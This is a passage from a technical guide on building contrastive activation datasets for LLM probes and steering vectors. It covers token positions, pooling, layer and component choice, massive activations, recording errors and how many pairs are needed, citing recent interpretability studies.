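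In "It's Canberra.", the token after the answer is also the final full stop, so the choice between them hardly matters. But in "It's Canberra, which became the seat of government in 1927.", the final full stop comes after a second claim, which could be true or false independently of the first.

### Four template tokens and 512 concepts

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, found very large differences in results between neighbouring template tokens. They built steering vectors for 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, with roughly 100 in each of five classes: fears, places that someone loves, personas, fields of expertise and moods.

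For the fear of marriage, each positive prompt starts with "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" and then asks for the model's thoughts on a statement such as "Life is what you make of it." The neutral prompts ask the same question without the prefix, but about different statements, such as "Truth is objective", so the two sets are not paired. The researchers used 400 statements, half with the prefix and half without. There are no completions, and every prompt ends with the same four template tokens, so any difference in activations at those tokens comes from the user's message.

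They kept the dataset fixed and changed only which of the four tokens they read. They extracted a direction from the activations with a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which fits a non-linear predictor and finds the direction that its output depends on most. They then steered nearly every layer, asked the model five questions per concept, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer showed the concept. For each question, they tried several steering strengths and kept the best result.

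| Position read, average score in % | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the header | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Newline | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen for each layer by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

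These percentages are average scores, though Davarmanesh and colleagues describe them as shares of concepts that they could steer. A concept counts as 0.6 if steering works on three of its five questions.

Moving the reading two tokens to the right lowers the score for fears from 74.5% to 10.3% and raises the score for moods from 72.5% to 99.0%. Someone who chose the position by testing only moods would pick the closing marker, then conclude that fears can hardly be steered. Earlier work on this benchmark used the closing marker for every concept. In one example, the concept was a fear of bacteria and the model was asked about the scariest thing in the world. The vector from the closing marker produced an answer about a never-ending nightmare. The vector from the position chosen by attention produced an answer about tapeworms in contaminated water, which is much closer to the concept, although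 tapeworms aren't bacteria.

The last row of the table comes from a simple rule. Let $w_\ell(t,j,p)$ be the share of its attention that token $t$ gives to token $j$ at layer $\ell$ when the model reads prompt $p$. If the prefix occupies tokens 1 to $P$, the whole prefix receives the share $S_\ell(t,p) = w_\ell(t,1,p) + \dots + w_\ell(t,P,p)$. With $t$ ranging over the four template tokens and $p$ over the prompts that have the prefix, the position to read at layer $\ell$ is

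$$t_\ell = \underset{t}{\arg\max}\;\max_{p}\; S_\ell(t,p)$$

For each candidate token, the rule sums the token's attention to the prefix in each prompt and keeps the highest total across prompts. It then selects the token with the highest value. The rule needs no steering runs, which helps because there are $4^{32}$ ways to choose one of four tokens at each of 32 layers.

The inner maximum makes the rule depend on a single prompt. Suppose the opening marker gives 30% of its attention to the prefix in one prompt and 10% in another, while the closing marker gives 22% and 20%. The rule picks the opening marker because 30% is the highest value, although the closing marker has the higher average. Replacing this maximum with an average lowered the overall score from 78.2% to 73.1%, and the score for places from 77.9% to 52.7%.

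Much of the improvement comes from using different tokens for different classes of concept. Choosing the best of the four fixed positions for each class would have given an average of 73.5%, though this figure is slightly inflated because the choice uses the test results. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the experts class, where the attention rule scored 78.6% and the best fixed position scored 54.7%. For the other four classes, choosing a position layer by layer was about as good as using the best single position.

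The reversal also occurs with the plain mean difference, where moving from the opening to the closing marker lowered the score for fears from 72.5% to 5.9% and raised the score for moods from 53.9% to 97.1%. The mean difference averaged at most 49.4% with a fixed position, but 74.4% with the attention rule. The second figure is higher than RFM's average with any fixed position, so a better choice of token made up for a simpler method.

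It is less clear why fears and moods behave so differently. A mood may already affect the first word of a reply, so information about it would have to be present at the tokens just before that word. The fear of marriage need not affect how a reply about life begins, so it may stay at an earlier token until a later token attends to it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested another selection rule, choosing the token whose activations change most when the prefix is added, but it did worse. They suggest that some of that change is unrelated to the concept, for instance because the prefix moves every later token to a new position.

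They also used attention to decide how much each prompt should count. Instead of labelling every prefixed prompt 1, they labelled it with the attention that its selected token gave to the prefix. With RFM, this raised the average on Llama 3.1 8B from 78.2% to 94.8%. On Llama 3.1 70B, it lowered the average from 83.0% to 72.5% with the original amount of data, but attention labels and ordinary labels performed about equally with three times as much. Attention labels may therefore need more data in some models. The mean-difference method can't use them without modification because it compares only two groups.

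Neither use of attention applies directly to the Canberra and Sydney pair, because it has no prefix carrying the concept. The best template token is unlikely to transfer between model families. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that templates have different numbers of tokens, which can change the best position to read.

### What the user asked and what the model will do

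Activations at different token positions can represent different properties of the same exchange. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at a token after the instruction. They found that activations at the first position mainly represented whether the request was harmful, while those at the second mainly represented whether the model would refuse it. When a model refused a harmless request, its activations at the end of the instruction could still mark the request as harmless.

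The directions from the two positions also had different effects. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without reversing its judgement of the instruction.

A dataset of harmful and harmless requests can easily confuse harmfulness with refusal. If the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, the labels for harmfulness and refusal are identical, and a probe can score perfectly at either position. A probe trained on activations from just before the reply may then detect refusal when it was meant to detect harmfulness. Including harmless requests that the model refuses would expose the mistake.

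*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas in chat models, also includes the token just before the reply, which is a newline in Gemma, among the positions it reads. It cites Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that activations at this position predict the emotion the model goes on to express. For an emotion described in the user's message, the tokens of that message would be a more obvious starting point.

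Two recent studies of personas use activations from different positions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) records activations at the last token of the formatted prompt, at the first token of the reply and averaged over the reply. Its experiments use only the last prompt token, because it captures the model's state before generation. *Persona Matters* uses the average over the reply, to match existing code. Neither study compares results across positions, so they don't show which is better.

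A reading at the end of the prompt also measures something different from an average over the reply. The model hasn't answered yet, so a vector built there from two opposed system prompts can hold only the effect of the instruction. *Persona Matters* keeps a reply only if a judge model gives it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. This filter ensures that the text behind a reply average shows the trait, but for a prompt reading it only changes which prompts stay in the dataset. It is therefore more natural to average over the reply when studying how a model behaves, and to read the end of the prompt when predicting how it will behave.

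With reasoning models, the last prompt token may be too early to read, even for prediction. Earlier chat models had to settle whether to refuse before the first word of the reply, but a reasoning model writes a chain of thought first. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that, in four open models, fixing a particular chain of thought greatly reduced the variation in refusal. In models trained on another model's output, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether the model refused. If the decision is made several sentences into the reasoning, a dataset builder can't expect to find it at the last prompt token. The end of the reasoning, just before the final answer, is a better position to read.

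### Averages and maxima

Instead of picking a position, a builder can pool several. Mean pooling averages the activations over a text. Max pooling takes the highest value of each number separately. Suppose the four tokens of "It's Canberra." have these two-dimensional activations:

| | It | 's | Canberra | . | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
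| Second number | 0 | 1 | −6 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The maximum, (7, 1), does not match the model's activation at any position. It keeps the city's 7 but loses its −6, although a large negative number can be as informative as a large positive one.

The maximum also increases with the number of tokens. For independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the highest of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 40 is 2.2 above it. If the truthful replies in a dataset are longer, max pooling therefore gives them higher values in every dimension. Averaging avoids this bias, but it dilutes the difference by including tokens whose activations don't differ. "It" and "'s" have identical activations in both halves of the pair, so averaging over all four tokens gives half the difference that averaging over the last two would.

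Results on which kind of pooling works best are mixed. In Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the task was to detect environmental, social and governance (ESG) topics in sentences from company reports and news articles. There were 2,000 labelled sentences for each topic. The researchers put every sentence into a fixed question about the topic and trained probes on the activations. These are the accuracies for the three smaller models they tested on two of the topics:

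| Accuracy in % | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| Environmental, Qwen3-8B | 95.1 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Environmental, Qwen3-14B | 94.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| Social, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4 | 91.2 | 92.1 |
| Social, Qwen3-8B | 90.3 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Social, Qwen3-14B | 90.5 | 91.7 | 92.0 |

On the environmental sentences, the choice changed accuracy by less than one point. On the social sentences, max pooling was best and the last token worst in all three models, with gaps of 1.5 to 1.9 points. On the governance sentences, Llama with max pooling had the best accuracy, 86.4%, but the last token was only 0.4 points behind. Hazenoot and colleagues suggest that max pooling helps on harder topics by picking up a few strong signals, which fits the social results better than the governance ones.

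Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the opposite for truthfulness and sentiment, with the last token separating the labels better than the maximum in all three models they tested. A plausible reason is that one strong signal is enough to identify a sentence as social, since any mention of a social topic counts, while whether an answer is true or a review favourable depends on how its parts fit together. The studies also differ in format, since Sadeghi and Becker read the last token of the text itself, without a chat template or a question after it.

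The ESG study also shows that the best way to read activations for detecting a topic may not be the best for measuring how much of a text is about it. The researchers built ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences about the topic and checked whether the probe's score rose with that number. For the environmental topic, the rank correlation was between 0.90 and 0.93 with mean pooling, but only between 0.70 and 0.80 with the last token. On single sentences, the last token had performed about as well as mean pooling or slightly better.

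Mean pooling was also less sensitive to the wording of the question. Across seven versions of the text around a governance sentence, accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points with the last token and by 0.6 to 2.4 points with the mean, depending on the model. The wording probably matters more at the last token because the model is about to answer the question there.

The mean also works better for properties that are spread evenly through a text. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that mean pooling outperformed the last token for vectors that represent a language, such as French. It attributes this to the last token's sensitivity to position and punctuation. A full stop looks the same in French and English, whereas nearly every word before it reveals the language.

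An average over tokens can skip the first few. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used a classifier to identify which of several steering vectors had been active while a model wrote a text. Its accuracy was close to chance on the earliest tokens and much higher on later ones. Sofroniew and colleagues left out the first tokens of their stories when they computed emotion vectors, and the classifier result supports doing the same for other properties that take a while to show, though this would work poorly for one-word answers.

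A high score from mean pooling can also be misleading. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared mean pooling with reading the last token for probes that detect errors. On Qwen2.5-3B, both did best at layer 27, with an AUROC of 0.986 for the mean and 0.991 for the last token. At layer 0, however, the mean already scored about 0.91, while the last token was near chance. The paper attributes this to the mean including tokens that come after the error. But the model has done very little processing at layer 0, so a score that high suggests that the words themselves reveal much of the label. When every prompt ends with the same token, that token can't reveal the label until attention has brought in information from the context.

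With mean pooling, a builder can average the activations within each reply and then average across replies, or average over all the tokens at once. If one reply has 10 tokens and another has 90, the first method weights them equally, while the second gives the longer reply 90% of the weight. The first is usually better for a contrastive dataset, because a few long replies could otherwise determine the vector's direction.

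### Matching activations token by token

Another approach keeps every token of the reply but compares each one with a similar token from the other set. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, did this with replies that need not have anything in common. In one of their datasets, the positive texts were answers to biomedical questions and the negative texts were replies to general instructions. They recorded the activation $\mathbf{a}$ of every reply token at one layer. For each positive activation $\mathbf{a}_i^+$, they then searched for the negative activation with the smallest cosine distance:

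$$j^*(i) = \underset{j}{\arg\min}\left(1 - \frac{\langle \mathbf{a}_i^+, \mathbf{a}_j^- \rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{a}_i^+ \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{a}_j^- \rVert}\right) \qquad\qquad \mathbf{v}_i = \mathbf{a}_i^+ - \mathbf{a}_{j^*(i)}^-$$

An activation reflects both the token and its context. Subtracting the activation at one full stop from the activation at another removes most of what full stops have in common and leaves the difference in context.

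Suppose "Canberra" has the activation (8, 3) and its full stop (1, 9), while "Sydney" has (7, 1) and its full stop (0, 9). Matching tokens by cosine distance pairs city with city and full stop with full stop, which gives the differences (1, 2) and (1, 0). Pairing "Canberra" with the full stop after "Sydney" would give (8, −6), which is mostly the difference between a city and a punctuation mark.

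This matching may not change the mean difference. In the example, the matched and mismatched differences both average (1, 1), because every activation appears once either way. Matching affects the average only if it uses some negative activations more often than others, which the method allows. Hiramatsu and colleagues searched within batches of 512 rather than across the whole dataset to keep a few negative activations from dominating.

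Matching does change the individual differences, which the researchers needed to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a small set of directions and rebuilds each difference from a few of them. In seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer, the directions they kept had more consistent effects on average than the mean difference did. This doesn't show that matching is better than reading one position, because the autoencoder and a strict filter also contributed, and the researchers didn't try the pipeline without matching. Single matched differences were seldom useful on their own. Of 128 picked at random, 13 passed the filter, compared with 36 of the autoencoder's 128 directions.

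Nearest-neighbour matching is also biased, because it pairs each positive token with the most similar negative token, and that similarity includes the behaviour itself. If a few replies in the negative set happen to show the behaviour, the search will tend to select tokens from them, and the subtraction will remove part of what the builder wanted to find. Contrast pairs that share most of their wording avoid this problem, because the builder can match tokens by their position in the sentence.

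### Which positions to try first

The evidence supports different starting points for different properties.

| Property | What must differ in the pair | Try first | Then try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful | The user's message | The last token of the message | Each template token before the reply |
| Of the reply, such as its tone or persona | The reply, or the instruction behind it | The average over the reply, without the first tokens if it is long | The last token before the reply, if the instructions differ |
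| A factual answer | The answer itself | The last token of the exact answer | The token after it, then the final full stop |

When prompts use a contrasting instruction, as the fear-of-marriage prompts do, it makes sense to test all the template tokens from the start. There are only a handful, and one run of the model is enough to record the activations at all of them.

A bad choice often shows in one of these ways:

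- The mean difference is exactly zero, or differs from it only by rounding. The reading comes before the first token that differs.
- A probe does well at layer 0. It is probably using the token itself, or with mean pooling the vocabulary.
- A probe for truth gives confident verdicts in the middle of a sentence, before there is a claim to judge.
- The score changes a lot when the builder rewords the question around the text or drops the final full stop.
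- Steering fails for one behaviour but works for others. Before deciding that the model can't be steered towards it, the builder should try the neighbouring tokens.

Testing the 11 positions in the first table at every layer of a 32-layer model gives 352 combinations, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. The builder should therefore choose the position using one set of demonstrations and measure the result on another.

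## Choosing the layer and component, and recording the activations

Each layer of a model produces an attention output, an MLP output and an updated residual stream at every token, so a model with 32 layers produces at least 96 vectors of the same length at the full stop of "It's Canberra." Whoever builds the dataset has to decide which of them to use.

### What each reading contains

The residual stream is a running sum that includes the token's own embedding, while an MLP output includes only what that one block added. Suppose a builder reads the token "Canberra" in one text and "Sydney" in the other, and the model has only two dimensions, the first for the city and the second for whether the answer is right. The differences between the two texts might be:

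| Positive minus negative | Attention adds | MLP adds | Residual stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | | (4, 0) |
| Layer 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Layer 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (5, 3) |
| Layer 3 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (4, 3) |

In the residual stream, the truth difference appears at layer 2 and remains at layer 3, mixed with the difference between the cities. The MLP output at layer 2 contains the truth difference without the city difference, but the MLP output at layer 3 has no truth difference. The MLP output therefore isolates truth better if the builder finds the right layer, while the exact layer matters less with the residual stream. The MLP output can still be confounded, because the MLP block reads the whole residual stream and its output can depend on the city too.

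The residual stream is the better default for probes and steering vectors. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes it as the most common site for steering, but notes that changing it can affect many later computations, which makes the effect less specific. MLP outputs are better for finding which layer computes something, or when a later edit will apply to them, as in SEA.

For a plain steering vector, the place of the intervention matters less than it seems. If a researcher adds $v$ to the MLP output, the residual stream becomes

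$$x_{l-1} + a_l + (m_l + v) = x_l + v$$

which is the same as adding $v$ to the residual stream after that layer. (Gemma 2 is an exception, because it normalises the MLP output before adding it to the sum.) Projections are different. Removing the second dimension from the residual stream at layer 2 leaves a difference of (5, 0), but removing it from the MLP output leaves (5, 1), because attention's contribution is still there. Projections must therefore come from the same layer and component that they will edit, and a probe must read the component it was trained on.

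In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared where to apply edits that are trained rather than computed from averages. In a small Llama model, they found that the MLP output was only 40–70% as large as the residual stream after the same layer. They recommend editing the residual stream, where their method came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. Adding a fixed vector has the same effect in either place, but these edits don't, because they depend on the activation they change. The result is therefore weak evidence about where to record a mean difference.

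Some recent models don't have a single residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design with several parallel streams, which every layer mixes before adding its output:

$$S_l = M_l\,S_{l-1} + d_l\,f_l(r_l\,S_{l-1})$$

$S_l$ is a matrix with one row per stream after layer $l$. $M_l$ mixes the rows, $r_l$ combines them into the layer's input, $f_l$ is what the layer computes from that input, and $d_l$ distributes the result over the streams. "The residual stream at layer 14" therefore refers to several vectors, and keeping only one may lose information. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a small model of this kind with four streams. They set a pair of streams to zero and then restored one of the two. For one pair, restoring the first stream undid 67% of the damage on average and restoring the second undid 82%, although the two held fairly similar representations.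 Until there is better evidence, recording every stream is safest.

### Which layer

Early evidence favoured steering near the middle of the network. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each behaviour's vector at each layer in turn and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. The effect was largest around layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. The activations began to cluster by behaviour slightly earlier, about a third of the way through the network, so the first layer where they cluster isn't necessarily the best one for steering.

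Qiu and colleagues got their best SEA result by editing the last 21 layers of Llama 2 Chat 7B. Editing only the top three layers gave an MC1 score of 38.43, about a point lower, and editing only the bottom three gave 36.23, slightly worse than no edit. The difference between those two scores is about 18 questions. They did not report a test of three middle layers, so their results don't conflict with those for CAA.

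The earliest layers are plausibly worth avoiding because the model has hardly processed the text there, and the last ones because few layers remain to act on a change to the activations. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) chose layer 40 because half the network came after it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied a trained steering vector at the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it acted directly on the output tokens and through the last MLP, largely bypassing attention.

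More recent work suggests that no single layer suits every behaviour. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, recorded 500 pair differences per concept at the last token of the prompt and computed their average pairwise cosine similarity at each layer. Layers where the differences pointed in similar directions were more likely to be good for steering, but these layers varied from concept to concept. Searching only the 15 best-scoring layers took 39.8% fewer trials, on average across three model families, to reach 95% of the best result found.

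*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) ranks layers by how well the positive and negative activations separate along the mean difference. The measure, $d'$, is the gap between the two group averages along that direction, divided by the typical spread within a group. In the toy dataset with Canberra, Ankara and Ottawa, the mean difference is (2, 1). Its dot products with the activations are 12, 8 and 13 for the positives and 5, 6 and 7 for the negatives. The averages are 11 and 6 and the typical spread is 1.63, so $d'$ is (11 − 6)/1.63, or about 3.1. Computing $d'$ needs no further runs of the model.

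The experiments covered five behaviours on three models. A full search tested 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 runs per behaviour, while testing only the three layers with the highest $d'$ took 15 runs. The table shows how much of the full search's improvement these shortcuts achieved.

| Activations behind the vector | Layer with the highest $d'$ | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, two-option questions | 83% | 97% |
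| Average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

These figures are medians, and some individual results were much worse. With vectors from the last prompt token, the hallucination score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.28 without steering to 0.97 at the best layer, but only to 0.60 at the best of the top three. The search also left out layers below 10 and above 31, although Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers.

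In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from choosing the layer by class separation. They steered five models towards six personality traits and measured the average probability of the intended answer. On Qwen2.5-3B, the average was 64.3% without steering, 63.9% with a random layer and 61.1% with the layer where the groups separated best. Their method picks the layer where the pair differences are most spread out, measured by the total length of the shortest network of lines that connects them. It scored 64.9%, or 71.8% in a version that first scales every difference to the same length.

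Nguyen and colleagues compared the new method with LayerNavigator, an earlier selection method, in 15 comparisons that steered all the chosen layers at once. The main version of the new method won seven, lost seven and tied one. The paper reports a more favorable record of 10 wins, four losses and a tie because it counts the better of the method's two versions in each comparison.

Their finding is hard to reconcile with that of Robertson and colleagues, who prefer layers where the differences point the same way. This may be because Nguyen and colleagues kept the steering strength at 1, while the other two groups tried several strengths, and a good layer can perform poorly at the wrong strength. None of these scores seems reliable enough to replace testing, but they can reduce the number of layers to test.

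Another approach converts each layer's activation directly into token probabilities to check whether the concept can already be read from that layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses this method to predict where steering will work. Hundia and colleagues object that the method needs a single correct token. An answer like "Canberra" is a single token, or close to it, but no single token represents sycophancy.

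### Vector norms and massive activations

A vector's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Residual stream vectors usually get longer from layer to layer, so a steering vector of a given length could be a strong push at layer 5 and a weak one at layer 30. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) scales every mean difference to length 1, so that only the strength setting controls the size of the push. This makes vectors easier to compare but discards the original length, which shows how far apart the two groups were, so it is better to store the raw vector and scale a copy. Norms also matter for controls, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) gives its random direction the same length as the CAA vector.

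A few coordinates of the residual stream can be far larger than all the others. Researchers have found that individual coordinates do have special meaning in practice, although in theory they should not. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, the algorithm commonly used to train these models, because it rescales each coordinate separately. The extreme cases, known as massive activations, occur in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early MLP blocks write these activations, which help the model direct attention to particular tokens and can be mostly independent of what the text says.

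Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effect on ordinary text in November 2026. In the middle layers of ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component. How much of this depended on the first token varied between models:

| Variance along the first component, in % | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
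|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no start token added | 98 | 91 | 91 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77 | 67 | 15 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96 | 92 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Recording activations at only one late token may therefore avoid the problem in Llama, but in Qwen2.5 or Pythia, leaving out the first position isn't enough.

A massive value cancels in the mean difference if it is the same in both halves of a pair. Averaging activations over each text's tokens can prevent this when the two texts differ in length. If the first token has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate and every other token has 0, the average is 100 for a text of 10 tokens and 50 for one of 20. The resulting difference of 50 comes from text length and is unrelated to the behaviour.

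Cosine similarities and covariances are more vulnerable to massive values. The activations (1000, 1) and (1000, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.999998, although their second coordinates are opposite. In an uncentred covariance, the first coordinate contributes 1,000,000 and the second contributes 1. SEA keeps enough directions to reach 99.8% of the squared total, so it would keep only the first. In practice, SEA may largely avoid this problem because it reads MLP outputs in later layers, and the massive values come mostly from early ones.

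Fitted probes seem to be much less affected. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four text classification tasks, with and without the first principal component. Average accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models.

There are several remedies, which a builder can combine:

- **Leaving out the first position and special tokens.** This is the simplest remedy, and should come first whenever the builder averages over tokens.
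- **Centring.** Subtracting the average activation removes a constant massive value. If the groups differ in size, the overall average is biased towards the larger one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the average of the group averages. With 90 positives at 10 and 10 negatives at 0, the overall average is 9 but the average of the group averages is 5.
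- **Scaling.** Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation stops large coordinates from dominating. Nguyen and colleagues do this to compare layers, but steer with the raw mean difference. A direction computed from scaled differences has to be multiplied by the standard deviations again before it is added to the model.
- **Filtering.** Discarding activations more than 5, 10 or 20 times as long as the median removed about 0.8% of them at the early and middle layers that Delisle and Tan tested, and largely solved the problem for one set of published autoencoders.
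- **Removing the first principal component.** The builder should estimate it from ordinary text, because in a small contrastive dataset the first component may be the behaviour itself.

The last remedy is only for the recorded vectors. When Delisle and Tan fixed this component at its average value while running Qwen2.5-7B, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between) rose from 13 to about 4,600.

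### Recording and storing

The procedure runs each text through the model once and generates nothing:

```
for each batch of demonstrations:
    for each demonstration d:
        text = apply_template(d.prompt, d.completion)
        if d has a completion:
            cut off anything the template adds after it
        else:
            keep the template tokens that open the reply
        ids[d] = tokenise(text, add_start_token = no)
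                 # "no" because the template already includes it

    ids, mask = pad(ids)        # mask: 1 = real token, 0 = padding
    for each d:
        last[d] = highest index where mask[d] is 1

    run one forward pass on (ids, mask)
        and capture the chosen component at every layer

    for each d and each layer:
        vector = captured[layer][d, last[d]]
        store vector, metadata
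```

The metadata should include the pair, the label, the source of the completion, the exact model version, the template, the layer and how layers were counted, the component, the token's index and text, and the number format. Without these details, nobody can tell later whether two sets of vectors are comparable.

For 2,000 prompts with three demonstrations each, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers of two bytes, the storage is

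$$2{,}000 \times 3 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.6 \text{ GB}$$

Storing one token per demonstration takes little enough space that the builder can record every layer and choose later. Storing 300 tokens per demonstration would take about 470 GB. If the builder only needs the average over those tokens, the program can compute it during the run and store it as one vector. A dataset with the last token, the average and three template tokens then takes about 8 GB.

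Two bytes per number is usually enough for storing activations but not for doing arithmetic on them. Bfloat16, a common two-byte format, spaces values between 512 and 1,024 by 4, so it stores 1,000 and 1,001 as the same number. This permanently erases small differences in massive coordinates. Sums and averages should use at least four bytes per number to keep rounding errors from building up. Delisle and Tan ran their models in two-byte formats but computed principal components with eight bytes per number.

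### Errors that raise no warning

Most recording mistakes still produce a vector of the right length, so the program carries on as normal. Each of these has a simple test:

| Error | What ends up in the dataset | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Padding on the unexpected side | The activation of a padding token | Run a short demonstration alone, then in a batch with a much longer one. The two vectors should match apart from rounding. |
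| Doubled start token | Activations from an input the model doesn't normally receive | Count the start tokens in the tokenised text. There should be exactly one if the model uses one. |
| Added end token | The activation of an end marker instead of the full stop | Turn the token at the recorded index back into text. |
| Layer index off by one | A neighbouring layer, or the embedding | Place the same token at the same position in two unrelated texts. Only the embeddings should match. |
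| Reading after normalisation | A rescaled vector | Add the layer's attention and MLP outputs to the previous residual stream. The sum should equal the recorded vector. |

The first and third errors are most likely when a program reads a fixed index, as happened in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*.

Layer numbers are confusing because some papers count the first layer as 0 and others as 1. For a model with 32 layers, the widely used Hugging Face library returns a list of 33 vectors per token, starting with the embedding at index 0. Index 14 is therefore the output of the fourteenth layer, which is layer 13 when counting from 0. In *Hidden states embedding tensors*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, users were unsure whether index 0 was the embedding and whether to take the first or the last entry.

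Attention and the MLP each receive a normalised copy of the residual stream, while the stream stays unnormalised, so a program that captures the MLP's input may record the normalised copy by mistake. In many models, the last entry in Hugging Face's list of hidden states has also passed through a final normalisation, so it isn't comparable with the others. In Pythia 160M, Delisle and Tan found 64% of the variance along the first component before the final normalisation and 6% after it.

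To check whether two vectors match, it is better to compare them number by number than to use cosine similarity, because a very large coordinate can push the similarity close to 1 even when the rest of the vector is wrong. If the builder later steers with the vector, a run at strength zero is also worth doing. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses one to check whether the software that applies the vector gives the same answers as the software that produced the original responses.

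## Testing the dataset before using it

For most behaviours, 100 to 150 contrast pairs are enough to settle the direction of the mean difference. A behaviour that the model represents inconsistently may need 250 or more. To see where such numbers come from, suppose that every pair's activation difference is the same vector $g$ plus random noise that is $r$ times as long as $g$ and spread over thousands of dimensions. Averaging $n$ pairs leaves $g$ as it was and shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The remaining noise is nearly perpendicular to $g$, so the cosine similarity between the mean difference and $g$ is about

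$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/n}}$$

| Pairs | $r = 2$ | $r = 3$ | $r = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Braun compared vectors computed from random subsets with the vector from the full set of 500 pairs. Cosine similarity reached 0.95 at about 150 pairs, and for most behaviours it had already passed 0.9 at 100 pairs.

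These figures are slightly too high because each subset was compared with the full set of 500 pairs it came from. With $r = 5$, the vector from a subset of 150 pairs would have a similarity of 0.95 with the vector from the full set but only 0.93 with $g$. If the differences were pure noise, with no common vector, the subset's similarity with the full set would still be $\sqrt{150/500}$, or about 0.55. A fairer test is to split the dataset into two halves that share no pairs. If the vectors from the two halves have a cosine similarity of $s$, the vector from the whole dataset has a similarity of about $\sqrt{2s/(1+s)}$ with $g$. For example, if $s = 0.8$, the similarity with $g$ is about 0.94.

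Newer models seem to need about as many pairs as older ones. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B and 70B with vectors from different numbers of pairs. Returns diminished at around 80 pairs, and 160 pairs worked almost as well as the full training set of about 800. Vectors from very small datasets also lowered scores on the MMLU benchmark more. At strength 2, a vector from a single pair cut the 70B model's score by 60%, compared with 8% for a vector from 89 pairs. The 8B model's score fell by 31% with one pair and did not fall with five or more.

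Adding more pairs reduces noise but doesn't remove a confound. If the true answer is always the less famous city, 10,000 pairs will give a very precise vector for truth mixed with obscurity. Braun's appendix has a possible example of a stable but ineffective vector. In small samples, the vectors for the easiest behaviour to steer and the behaviour ranked 32nd out of 36 were about equally similar to their reference vectors (0.90 ± 0.09 and 0.90 ± 0.08), but the second hardly steered the model.

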